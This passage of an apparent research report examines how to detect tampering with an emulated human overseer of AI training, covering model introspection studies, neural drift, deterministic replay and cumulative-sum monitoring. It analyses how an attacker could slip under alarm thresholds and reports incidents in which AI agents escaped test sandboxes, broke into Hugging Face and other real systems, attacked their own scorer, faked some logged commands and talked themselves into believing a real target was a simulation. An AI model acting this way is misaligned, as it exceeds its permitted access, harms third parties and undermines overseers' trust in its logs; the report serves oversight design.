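The small model could still manage a harder task, identifying which of ten sentences Hahami and colleagues had injected a concept into. It chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, but only when the injection was in the early layers. A general tendency to say yes can't produce this result, so comparisons look like a better test than yes-or-no questions.

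Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that large models can detect that something is wrong without identifying it. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. The controls were less clean than the absence of false alarms suggests, because at one of the best settings for detection Qwen answered 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Its detection rate was higher, but the difference between the two rates is a fairer measure of its ability than the detection rate alone.

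In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more serious problem for a tampering alarm. They added trials in which the text told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left alone. Two models that had seemed able to detect injections often reported one in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "text manipulation", they couldn't reliably tell it apart from an injection. They may have been reacting to anything unusual. An overseer with the same limitation might raise a false alarm after reading a shocking but accurate report.

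Researchers disagree about how much models know about themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have access to facts about their own behaviour that outsiders lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. It describes a model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour could. It also describes cases where models' judgements about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

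### How much carries over to an emulation

The human evidence comes from the kind of mind that would be emulated, but most of it doesn't involve a precise, deliberate change to the brain. Choice blindness experiments use forged records, and strokes are much cruder than a deliberate edit. The mouse experiments did make deliberate changes to the brain, but mice can't report on them. The language-model experiments combine a precise internal change with a direct question about it, but these models learned to talk about themselves from human writing and from training that rewards certain answers, so their detection rates aren't reliable estimates for an emulated person.

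In these experiments, people and language models both gave fluent, confident explanations for choices they hadn't made, so such an explanation is no sign that a mind is intact. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma detected about half of 500 concepts at an average rate of 66 per cent, and the rest at only 9 per cent. If answers to repeated questions were independent, asking five times would reveal over 99 per cent of the first group and about 37 per cent of the second. An attacker's edits would not be a random sample, however, because an attacker with a stolen copy of the overseer could look for edits that it rarely detects.

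### Using the overseer's own reports

Suppose an overseer notices 20 per cent of edits, as Opus 4.1 did with injected concepts, and raises a false alarm 3 per cent of the time, which is about the highest rate consistent with no false alarms in 100 trials. If the company puts the chance that somebody has edited the overseer at 1 per cent, an alarm raises it to about 6 per cent, while silence lowers it only to about 0.8 per cent. The company should therefore investigate alarms and never treat silence as evidence of safety. Asking the overseer once every working day would produce seven or eight false alarms a year, which seems acceptable if each delays training by a day or two.

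Where possible, the company should ask the overseer for comparisons, such as which of ten recent conclusions the overseer finds hardest to explain. It could also mix in questions with obvious answers to reveal a general tendency to agree. It should tell the overseer what tampering might feel like, since the models did better when they knew what to look for. An overseer who expects to be retired after raising an alarm has a reason to keep quiet, so the company should promise to investigate before deciding anything about the overseer's future.

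The company could measure the detection rate directly by making known changes to consenting test copies, then asking them and some unaltered copies the same questions. This would replace the borrowed figures with measured ones, though only for the changes tested. The experiment could also harm the copies, and each copy would be another target for thieves.

Private notes could help an overseer notice that its opinion had changed, but only if the attacker cannot alter them. The survey in Hall and colleagues' experiment was, in effect, the participants' own notes. Once their answers had been altered, many participants trusted the survey over their memories and argued for the altered answers. Notes on the overseer's own computer could mislead it in the same way, and an attacker who controlled the simulator could alter even well-protected notes as the overseer read them.

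The overseer should therefore record its reasons, doubts and confidence in a separate append-only log as it works. Before it signs a decision, an outsider should ask it to explain its reasoning from memory and compare the answer with the log. In the photograph experiment, some people described a smile that wasn't in the picture they held, and an outsider with a record of their original choice could have seen why. One discrepancy may be ordinary forgetting or a sensible change of mind. But if the overseer no longer remembers a serious doubt it recorded that morning, the company should stop the decision and replay the day from a snapshot.

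## Long-term observation of natural change and how to tell it from tampering

If an overseer's explanation no longer matches its log, somebody may have edited the overseer, or it may have learned something new. Healthy minds change all the time. If the overseer in the training run had the same state after reviewing fifty plans as before, it would remember none of them, which would suggest a fault or a rewind. Guards therefore need to know how much drift (change from ordinary experience and learning) to expect in a mind that nobody has tampered with.

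### Brain activity that shifts while behaviour stays the same

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, followed neurons in five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze that began with white or black walls, and had to remember the colour to turn the right way at the end. They had already mastered the task and performed it almost perfectly throughout. On any one day, about 29 per cent of active neurons carried information about the type of trial, but only about 2 per cent of the neurons followed did so on every day the researchers could identify them. The task depended on the parietal cortex, because when the researchers inhibited it in a separate group of mice, correct turns fell from about 85 per cent to just above chance.

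Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found even less stability in the brain's response to smells. They recorded 379 cells in six mice over 32 days, and only 2.8 per cent responded stably to the test smells. A program trained to identify the smells from the first day's activity performed close to chance on the last day's. Some mice also learned that one smell came with an electric shock. They kept trying to escape the smell, although their neural response to it drifted about as fast as their response to other smells. Daily exposure to a smell more than halved the rate of drift, but the effect disappeared when the exposure stopped.

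*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses how behaviour could stay the same despite this. Neurons may change in ways that cancel out in the brain areas that receive their signals. Suppose a later area responds only to the sum of two neurons' activity. If one falls from 7 to 5 and the other rises from 3 to 5, both have changed a lot but the sum is still 10.

Researchers disagree about how much of the drift starts in the brain. Sadeh, Clopath and Palmer point out in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) that an animal's arousal strongly affects its neural activity, so a change in arousal can look like drift. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026), Yuan, Serences and Aoi tracked the gaze of 14 adults who viewed the same pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks. The participants gradually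 looked at different parts of the pictures. When the researchers dimmed the parts people had ignored in each session and fed the results to an artificial visual network, the network's activity also drifted, although its connections never changed.

But behaviour doesn't seem to explain all of the drift. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that differences in behaviour or surroundings had no detectable effect on the rate of drift in mice in a tightly controlled virtual world. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, only 164 of the 391 neurons that marked a particular place on day 1 marked the same place on day 5. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift* (2026), GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues markedly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells that feed into it. Someone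 who controlled an emulation's simulator might therefore be able to speed up natural drift, perhaps to disguise other changes.

Drift also varies between brain areas. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* reports that individual neurons in the motor cortex of trained mice remained stable for more than a month. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) recorded two people who imagined reaching for targets, one over 1,106 days and the other over 871. After aligning the recordings from different days, the researchers found a stable pattern across groups of neurons.

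A guard who compared each neuron in an overseer with its state a month earlier would probably find differences almost everywhere. Patterns across many neurons look like a better baseline. In the maze experiment, the population's overall statistics were similar each day even though individual neurons changed roles.

The speed of a change isn't a reliable sign of its cause either. Micou and O'Leary (2026) found in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that measured drift doesn't follow the pattern they would expect from many small random steps. They discuss how abrupt jumps in a few cells can also add up to drift, so a sudden change in part of an overseer's brain could be natural.

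### How much people and language models change

An overseer's personality matters more to the company than the activity of its neurons, and personality changes too. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. Average levels of the five main personality traits changed over the lifespan about as much as life satisfaction, self-esteem or income did, and often more. But 887 Americans surveyed for the paper expected personality to change less than nearly every other characteristic they were asked about. People who guard an overseer may share this belief and mistake ordinary development for an attack.

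Averages don't show whether individuals keep their rank on a trait, so researchers measure that with a correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, from the most cautious person to the least. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of 0.56 over six years. The students' agreeableness also rose by 0.72 standard deviations, the largest change in any of the five traits. An overseer that became more agreeable might find it harder to refuse a plan. If it did a forty-hour review every working day, it would complete six years of full-time work in about fifteen months.

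Over a lifetime, the connection between earlier and later personality can become very weak. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) studied Scots whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics in about 1950. In their late seventies, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the characteristics, perhaps partly because teachers and friends judge people differently. Harris and colleagues found significant stability in one characteristic, steadiness of mood, when they used a model that allowed for differences between raters.

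Language models can change much faster. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) measured how closely the internal activity of three open-weight models matched their usual character as helpful assistants. The models stayed close to that character in coding conversations but moved away in conversations that resembled therapy or explored the models' own nature. Changes like these last only as long as the conversation, because the model's weights stay the same.

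Training changes a language model's weights, so its effects last. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. An emulation would learn from every conversation, so it has no clear equivalent of this division between talking and training. How fast language models change is a poor guide to how fast a person would, but the experiment shows that narrow experience can have broad effects on a mind's character.

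### Why two copies of the same overseer diverge

On ordinary computers, a guard can't distinguish tampering from natural change by running two copies of the overseer with the same inputs and comparing them, because rounding can make the copies differ even if neither has been tampered with. The rounded result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. A typical computer calculates (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. When thousands of chips add up the signals arriving at a neuron, the order can depend on which chip finishes first.

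The leaky neuron model shows how such a tiny difference can matter. If a neuron fires at a threshold of 1, and rounding leaves its voltage just above 1 in one copy and just below 1 in the other, only one of them fires. The neurons connected to it then receive different signals. In a chaotic system, a small difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀ · 2^(t/T)

where T is the time the difference takes to double. A difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, needs 53 doublings to reach 1. If each doubling took a tenth of a second, the two copies would have noticeably different brain activity after about five seconds. Even if each took a minute, they would diverge within an hour.

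In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, using the setting that should make it always choose the most likely next token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then some said "Queens, New York" where others said "New York City". When the researchers made the computer do its arithmetic in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

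Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that the brain's noise could make even a perfect emulation develop very differently from the original person. Two diverging copies might still make much the same judgements, because two brains can reach the same conclusion even when the timing of every spike differs. A mismatch between copies proves tampering only if engineers have first removed every innocent cause.

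### Replaying the overseer's work

Replay is a check that does remove those causes. After a review in the training run, it would work like this:

1. The company loads the last verified snapshot onto a second machine and checks its signature.
2. The second machine runs the same simulator and receives the same messages at the same points in simulated time.
3. The company compares the overseer's decision and a hash of its final state with those from the first machine.
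4. If anything differs, a third machine repeats the replay, which helps to show whether one of the first two had a hardware fault.

If someone erased one of the overseer's doubts at noon, the replayed copy would still have it, and the two would end in different states. Guards could detect this without knowing which neurons held the doubt or how much people normally change in a day. Natural learning causes no alarm, because the replayed copy learns the same things.

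The arithmetic must be deterministic, so every machine has to add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. In a speed test by He and colleagues, a language model took about 60 per cent longer to run with deterministic arithmetic than without it. The saved state must also include the random-number generator's seed, as in Parno and colleagues' defence against rollback. Shores suspects that such generators can't reproduce the brain's noise and that an emulation may need analogue hardware, whose signals vary continuously. If he's right, exact replay would be impossible.

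The log must also be complete. A forty-hour review contains 1.44 billion steps if each lasts a tenth of a millisecond, and a message that arrives one step late could change everything after it. If the simulated body and environment are part of the saved state, the log only needs to record inputs from outside, such as messages, clock readings and instructions from the exoself. This would take up very little space compared with the brain.

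Finally, the attacker must not be able to reach the second machine, so it needs different administrators and no connection to the first except the log. It must also start from a state the company has already verified. If it started from an edited snapshot, both machines would reproduce the edit's effects.

A full replay needs as much computation as the original review. The company could avoid most of the delay by running the second machine a few minutes behind the first. Replaying one review in ten would take less computation, but an attacker who needed only one false approval would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. It would be better to replay every approval before training starts. Any refusals since the last verified state would also need replaying, because an edit made during one review could affect the next.

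Hashes saved during the review would help investigators find when an edit happened. Each hash takes about 100 seconds, so if the overseer paused for each one, saving a hash after every ten minutes of review would use about a seventh of the total time. After a mismatch, investigators could replay in more detail just the ten minutes before the first wrong hash.

A dishonest host could run an untouched copy alongside the edited overseer and report the copy's hashes. But the signed decision would still have to match the replay, so the replay would reveal a different verdict from the edited overseer.

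Replay also creates a second copy of the overseer that could be stolen, and if emulations are conscious, a second person lives through the forty hours. The overseer should agree to this beforehand. The company must also decide whether the second copy will be deleted, keep running separately or be stored.

### Comparing an overseer with its baseline

A cheaper method is to monitor the overseer's behaviour. Before the overseer starts work, the company gives it a set of training plans to judge and records its answers, its confidence and the time it takes. The company then gives it similar plans at intervals and looks for changes. The plans have to vary because an overseer that remembers the test might repeat its old answers.

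A test for tampering can look accurate even though nearly all its alarms are false. This would happen if it detected 90 per cent of tampering and gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of clean checks, but only 1 in every 10,000 checks involved tampering.

| In a million checks | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 90 | 10 |
| No tampering | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9 per cent, are correct. With one check per working day, the company would see two or three false alarms a year and one real case of tampering every forty years. Its staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before a real one came.

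Repeating the test helps if the two results are independent. Two alarms in a row would then be right about 45 per cent of the time. But if the overseer has become more lenient through ordinary experience, it will fail the second test for the same reason as the first. Replay is a better follow-up because natural drift doesn't affect it, and two or three replays a year would require few resources.

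The company should also consider when an alarm occurs, because an attacker is more likely to act just before an important decision. If the chance of tampering on such a day were 1 in 100, about 48 per cent of alarms on those days would be due to tampering.

A patient attacker could try to stay below the alarm threshold by changing the overseer a little each day. Suppose the company measures how lenient the overseer is, and an alarm goes off when the score is three standard deviations of day-to-day variation above the baseline. If the attacker has made the overseer one standard deviation more lenient, the alarm would take an average of 44 checks to go off.

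A cumulative test adds up small differences that a single check would ignore. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a well-known version in 1954:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is today's score, measured in standard deviations above the baseline, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k at 0.5, a daily score of 1 raises the total S by 0.5 each day. If the alarm goes off when S exceeds 5, it takes about ten checks on average to detect the more lenient overseer. Both tests would give a false alarm less than once in 700 checks, assuming the scores follow a bell curve and don't depend on each other.

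The attacker can respond with a smaller change. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 140 checks to detect, though it would also do less to get a bad plan approved. Natural drift is a more serious difficulty because it accumulates too. The medical students' rise in agreeableness would eventually set off this test if it appeared in an overseer.

The company could update the baseline to follow the overseer's recent behaviour, but the baseline would then also follow a slow attack. Keeping the original baseline as well would at least show how far the overseer has moved in total. Some alterations would not show up against either baseline. For example, Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave hostile answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the question, so ordinary test questions would not have revealed the change.

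### Comparing an overseer with its siblings

Siblings, meaning copies that start from the same snapshot and have different experiences, can show how much drift to expect. Suppose ten siblings review the training of other models for the same length of time and become 0.3 points more lenient on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the overseer has become 0.9 points more lenient, it is three standard deviations from its siblings' average, and the company should find out why. A change of 0.4 points would look ordinary, even if it would have set off an alarm against a fixed baseline.

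Ten siblings give only a rough idea of the normal range, and each needs as much computation as the overseer. They may also share a flaw in the snapshot or simulator. They are most useful if the supervised AI has had no contact with them.

The overseer may differ from its siblings only because it has seen better evidence. The company could test this by showing some of the siblings the same evidence. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests watching for minds that endorse options their less-informed versions strongly oppose, or whose disagreements with differently informed versions can't be resolved through discussion. If the siblings read everything the overseer has read and still can't see why it trusts the supervised AI, the company has good reason to suspend the overseer's power to approve anything.

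### Changes that replay cannot expose

The three tests detect different kinds of change.

| Cause of the change | Replay | Baseline | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the running state | Mismatch | Alarm if the edit affects the test answers | Alarm if the edit affects the answers they compare |
| The approved simulator has a hidden flaw | Match | Alarm if the test triggers the flaw | Possibly no alarm, because they share the flaw |
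| The supervised AI supplies false or selected evidence | Match | Possible alarm | Possible alarm |
| The overseer learns from honest evidence | Match | Possible alarm | Possible alarm |

The last two rows of the table are the same, which is the main weakness of all this monitoring. Suppose the supervised AI answers the overseer's questions truthfully for fifty reviews but always chooses examples that make it look safe, and the overseer gradually comes to trust it. Every message is in the log, so the replayed overseer comes to trust the AI too, and the final states match exactly.

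Experience can influence a brain in this way even at a basic level. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that what mice saw influenced how the line orientations preferred by individual neurons shifted over time. Changes in the mice's behaviour couldn't account for the shift. An attacker who chose what an overseer saw over a long period might likewise push its natural drift in a direction useful to the attacker, though steering a visual preference is very different from steering a judgement.

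To look for such influence, investigators could restart the overseer from before the fifty reviews, replace the AI's chosen examples with a random sample of its behaviour, and see whether the overseer still approved the plan. They would have to repeat both versions with different random numbers, because changing a single word could alter what a chaotic brain does next. If the overseer approved the plan in 18 of 20 runs with the chosen examples and 8 of 20 with the random sample, the selection probably affected its verdict.

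This experiment's forty runs of fifty reviews would take 4,000 hours of computing on one overseer's machine, or more than five months. The experiment also requires a record of the AI's behaviour that the AI didn't select. The company should therefore have its testers collect random samples of that behaviour from the beginning, and use short versions of the experiment for the most important decisions.

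### Who decides which changes are legitimate

Whether a change counts as tampering depends on who has the authority to approve it. If only the company has that authority, it could edit an overseer to make it less cautious and call the edit maintenance, or call an inconvenient new doubt "drift" to justify resetting the overseer. Real drift could also be missed, because an overseer that has become too trusting may sincerely describe the change as wisdom.

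*AGI and Lock-in* points out that perfectly preserved files don't guarantee stable values. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can shift them. A very conservative institution could keep its AI systems away from any information or reasoning that might change their values, but in the extreme case it would have to stop making progress in philosophy. An overseer this protected might be unable to judge a new kind of AI, because it could never revise what it thought was dangerous.

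A fairer rule would judge how the change came about instead of whether people like the result. A change is more likely to be legitimate if the overseer had accurate evidence it could check and time to think about it, and less likely if the change involved secret edits, false reports or evidence that an interested party selected. The overseer's own view also deserves some weight. If it learns that the AI chose the examples it was shown, and still holds the new opinion after seeing a random sample, the opinion looks more like learning than manipulation.

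A panel from outside the company could apply the rule, with access to the logs and the power to order a replay. The company might at first hide from the panel whether the change had made the overseer stricter or more lenient, so that members' hopes for the project would influence them less. The overseer should be able to appeal to the panel before a reset. While the panel decides, the overseer could still refuse plans, but the training machines should not accept its approvals.

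## Case reports of compromised build systems and AI agents outside their limits

Replays, logs and review panels can protect an emulated overseer only if the attacker hasn't already reached the computers these safeguards depend on. Real incidents provide evidence about the two assumptions behind guarding those computers so closely: that attackers compromise trusted infrastructure, and that AI systems reach machines their developers meant to keep from them.

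### Two attacks through trusted software

In 2020, attackers tampered with Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds, without changing its stored source code. According to the security company CrowdStrike, malware on SolarWinds' build server replaced one source file whenever the server compiled Orion, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compiled program and began distributing it as an ordinary update in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used it to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

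Nobody traced the break-ins to Orion for more than eight months. The altered update did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, so a short test would have found nothing wrong. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, began investigating when it noticed somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. An overseer doing one review every working day would have signed more than 180 decisions between the first altered update and its discovery.

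Remote attestation would not have revealed this attack, because SolarWinds would have published the hash of the altered file as the correct one. Compiling the same source code on a separate machine would have produced a different file and exposed the change. SolarWinds later started building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. An attacker using the name Jia Tan joined the project as a volunteer, did useful work on it from 2021, and became one of its maintainers. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Like the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, it did nothing for anyone without the key. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the instructions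 that activated it were only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor 34 days after the first of these releases, having noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached only some test and fast-moving versions of Linux, and their distributors withdrew it. The discovery is a reason to time an overseer from outside, but it depended partly on luck, since a better-written backdoor might have caused no noticeable delay. Compiling the software twice would not have helped, because anyone who started from the packaged release would have built the same backdoor.

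An AI that helped write a brain simulator could earn trust as Jia Tan did, by doing good work for years before making one harmful change. Reviewers who judged the change by its author's record would probably accept it.

AI companies also depend on outside software. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes unauthorized use of a restricted Anthropic model to a chain of breaches at third parties. Attackers allegedly breached one tool in the chain, LiteLLM, because of fake security credentials from one of its suppliers.

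### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, so they could take many actions on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, but the models were still supposed to have no internet access. Agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

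According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator access to a group of its computers, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and confirms that its published software packages were clean.

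Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI discovered its link to the intrusion on 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys while investigating an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

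OpenAI had received earlier warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises its failure to act on them:

- On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents on a server that was meant only to supply software packages.
- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, and they decided that the test didn't need to stop.
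- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the package server. They rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the day OpenAI understood what had happened. Monitoring raised alerts several times, but the people who received them underestimated each one. A company that uses emulated overseers should therefore decide in advance which alarms stop training, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is on call.

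The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. One of them replaced a trusted software image in the company's package store with an image it controlled, to try to get the replacement running on the machine it had to break into for its test. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Of these cases, this one is the most similar to SolarWinds, with an AI as the attacker. An overseer's computer that fetched its simulator from that store could have started a tampered version after its next restart, unless it checked the file against a hash kept somewhere else.

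On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of another part of OpenAI's systems and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. An overseer's signing key would be at risk if it were stored in a service like that, which is another reason to keep it on a separate device.

### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models had learned to keep trying, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training run used to produce the main model involved, attempts to probe computers outside the task became more common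 as training went on.

The independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, working with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They agree with OpenAI about the effect of impossible tasks but describe a different motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours. They then wrongly came to believe that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

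METR's version, in which the system studies the scorer instead of stealing answers to evade a test, is more worrying for an overseer. Such a system is looking for weaknesses in whatever judges it, and an emulated overseer would be its judge.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether agents falsified the records. METR estimates that agents had faked some of the commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, although it found only small trials of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the two organisations may be describing different logs. The difference matters for replay, which depends on an accurate log.

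METR's account can't establish what caused the behaviour. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

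The transcripts were also so long that METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies, but said it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack for Hugging Face because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a freely available model on its own machines. An overseer's company should have a capable investigating model ready before anything goes wrong, and that model should not be related to the supervised AI.

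After the incident, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved, removed the package server from its test environment and restricted network access. It also expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

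Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests had left the connection open, so the models could get online without escaping. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the target was real. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

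Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that downloads new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials through that scanner and used them to gain further access. An AI could also break in through the program that inspects an overseer's incoming messages, so that program should have no access to anything valuable.

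Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. A supervised AI could likewise mistake a real overseer for part of a test and attack it.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also described two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. This was only the developer's account, as Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners had adopted new rules, such as confirming before each test that the environment is sealed. It also built a monitor that blocks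 escape attempts.

### Incidents from August to November

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during other security tests. In September, YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had read non-public files on an internal Australian government server and written files to it. Australia began a forensic investigation.

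On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public. It also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. No court has tested these claims. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and argues that all large developers face such risks. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside research groups study its internal systems, though it can withhold some material.

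AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes another case, involving agents that supposedly used a Google model. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which noticed the activity but couldn't confirm which model was responsible. When the experimenters moved the agents to a copy of the site, some recognised the copy and found their way back to the original. A company using a decoy overseer to occupy an attacker might have the same problem.

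The delays are long compared with the two hours that the overseer in the training run needs for a review.

| Incident | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Over eight months from the first altered update | A customer investigated an unfamiliar phone |
| XZ Utils | 34 days from the first altered release | An engineer investigated slow logins |
| Hugging Face | About two and a half days | The victim's own monitoring |
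| Anthropic's tests | About three months for the earliest | A search of old records |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September, as alleged | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop | Human reviewers |

A forged approval could therefore start a training stage long before anyone discovered the break-in that produced it, which strengthens the case for replaying each approval before acting on it.

### Why these cases give no rates

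The closest thing to a rate is Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But this figure depends on how many tests were accidentally left connected to the internet, and the rate among those tests alone could be much higher. The Hugging Face attack is even harder to count. When it began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. Because they were influencing one another, treating them as hundreds of independent failures would be misleading.

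The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look and what they count. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search. California counts more than 80 incidents at one company, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that AI companies and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands. These totals exclude successful attacks that nobody has noticed.

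Most of the AI cases come from tests, often with safeguards switched off or settings misconfigured. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. This finding is less reassuring for an overseer of training than for the public, because the model under review would be unfinished and might have none of those protections.

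None of the incidents involved an emulation or showed an AI altering its overseer's mind. The closest parallel is OpenAI's finding that models sometimes tried to insert malicious code into the system that graded them. An automated grader is a much easier target than an emulated brain, because an attacker can read its code and work out which change would produce a pass. The cases are good evidence that a capable AI might reach an overseer's computer, but they provide little evidence about whether it could then change the overseer's judgement to its advantage.

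## Expert estimates of when emulations could exist and who would build them

AI agents that break into computers already exist, but nobody has built an emulated overseer. If advanced AI arrives before emulation, it will probably help to map the brain, choose the brain parameters and write the simulator for the overseer that later supervises it. The overseer's owners would then need compilers that predate the AI, machine-checked proofs and independent builders to limit what the AI could have hidden. If emulation had come first, people could have built an overseer with ordinary tools and tested it for years before any AI could tamper with it.

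### What brain models can do today

The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal with a complete wiring diagram. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have finished proofreading maps of a female's brain and of a male's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a simulation of more than 127,000 leaky neurons. They set each connection's strength by multiplying its synapse count by a single number used for the whole brain. They adjusted that number until simulated sugar made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They fitted no other parameters, and the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right.

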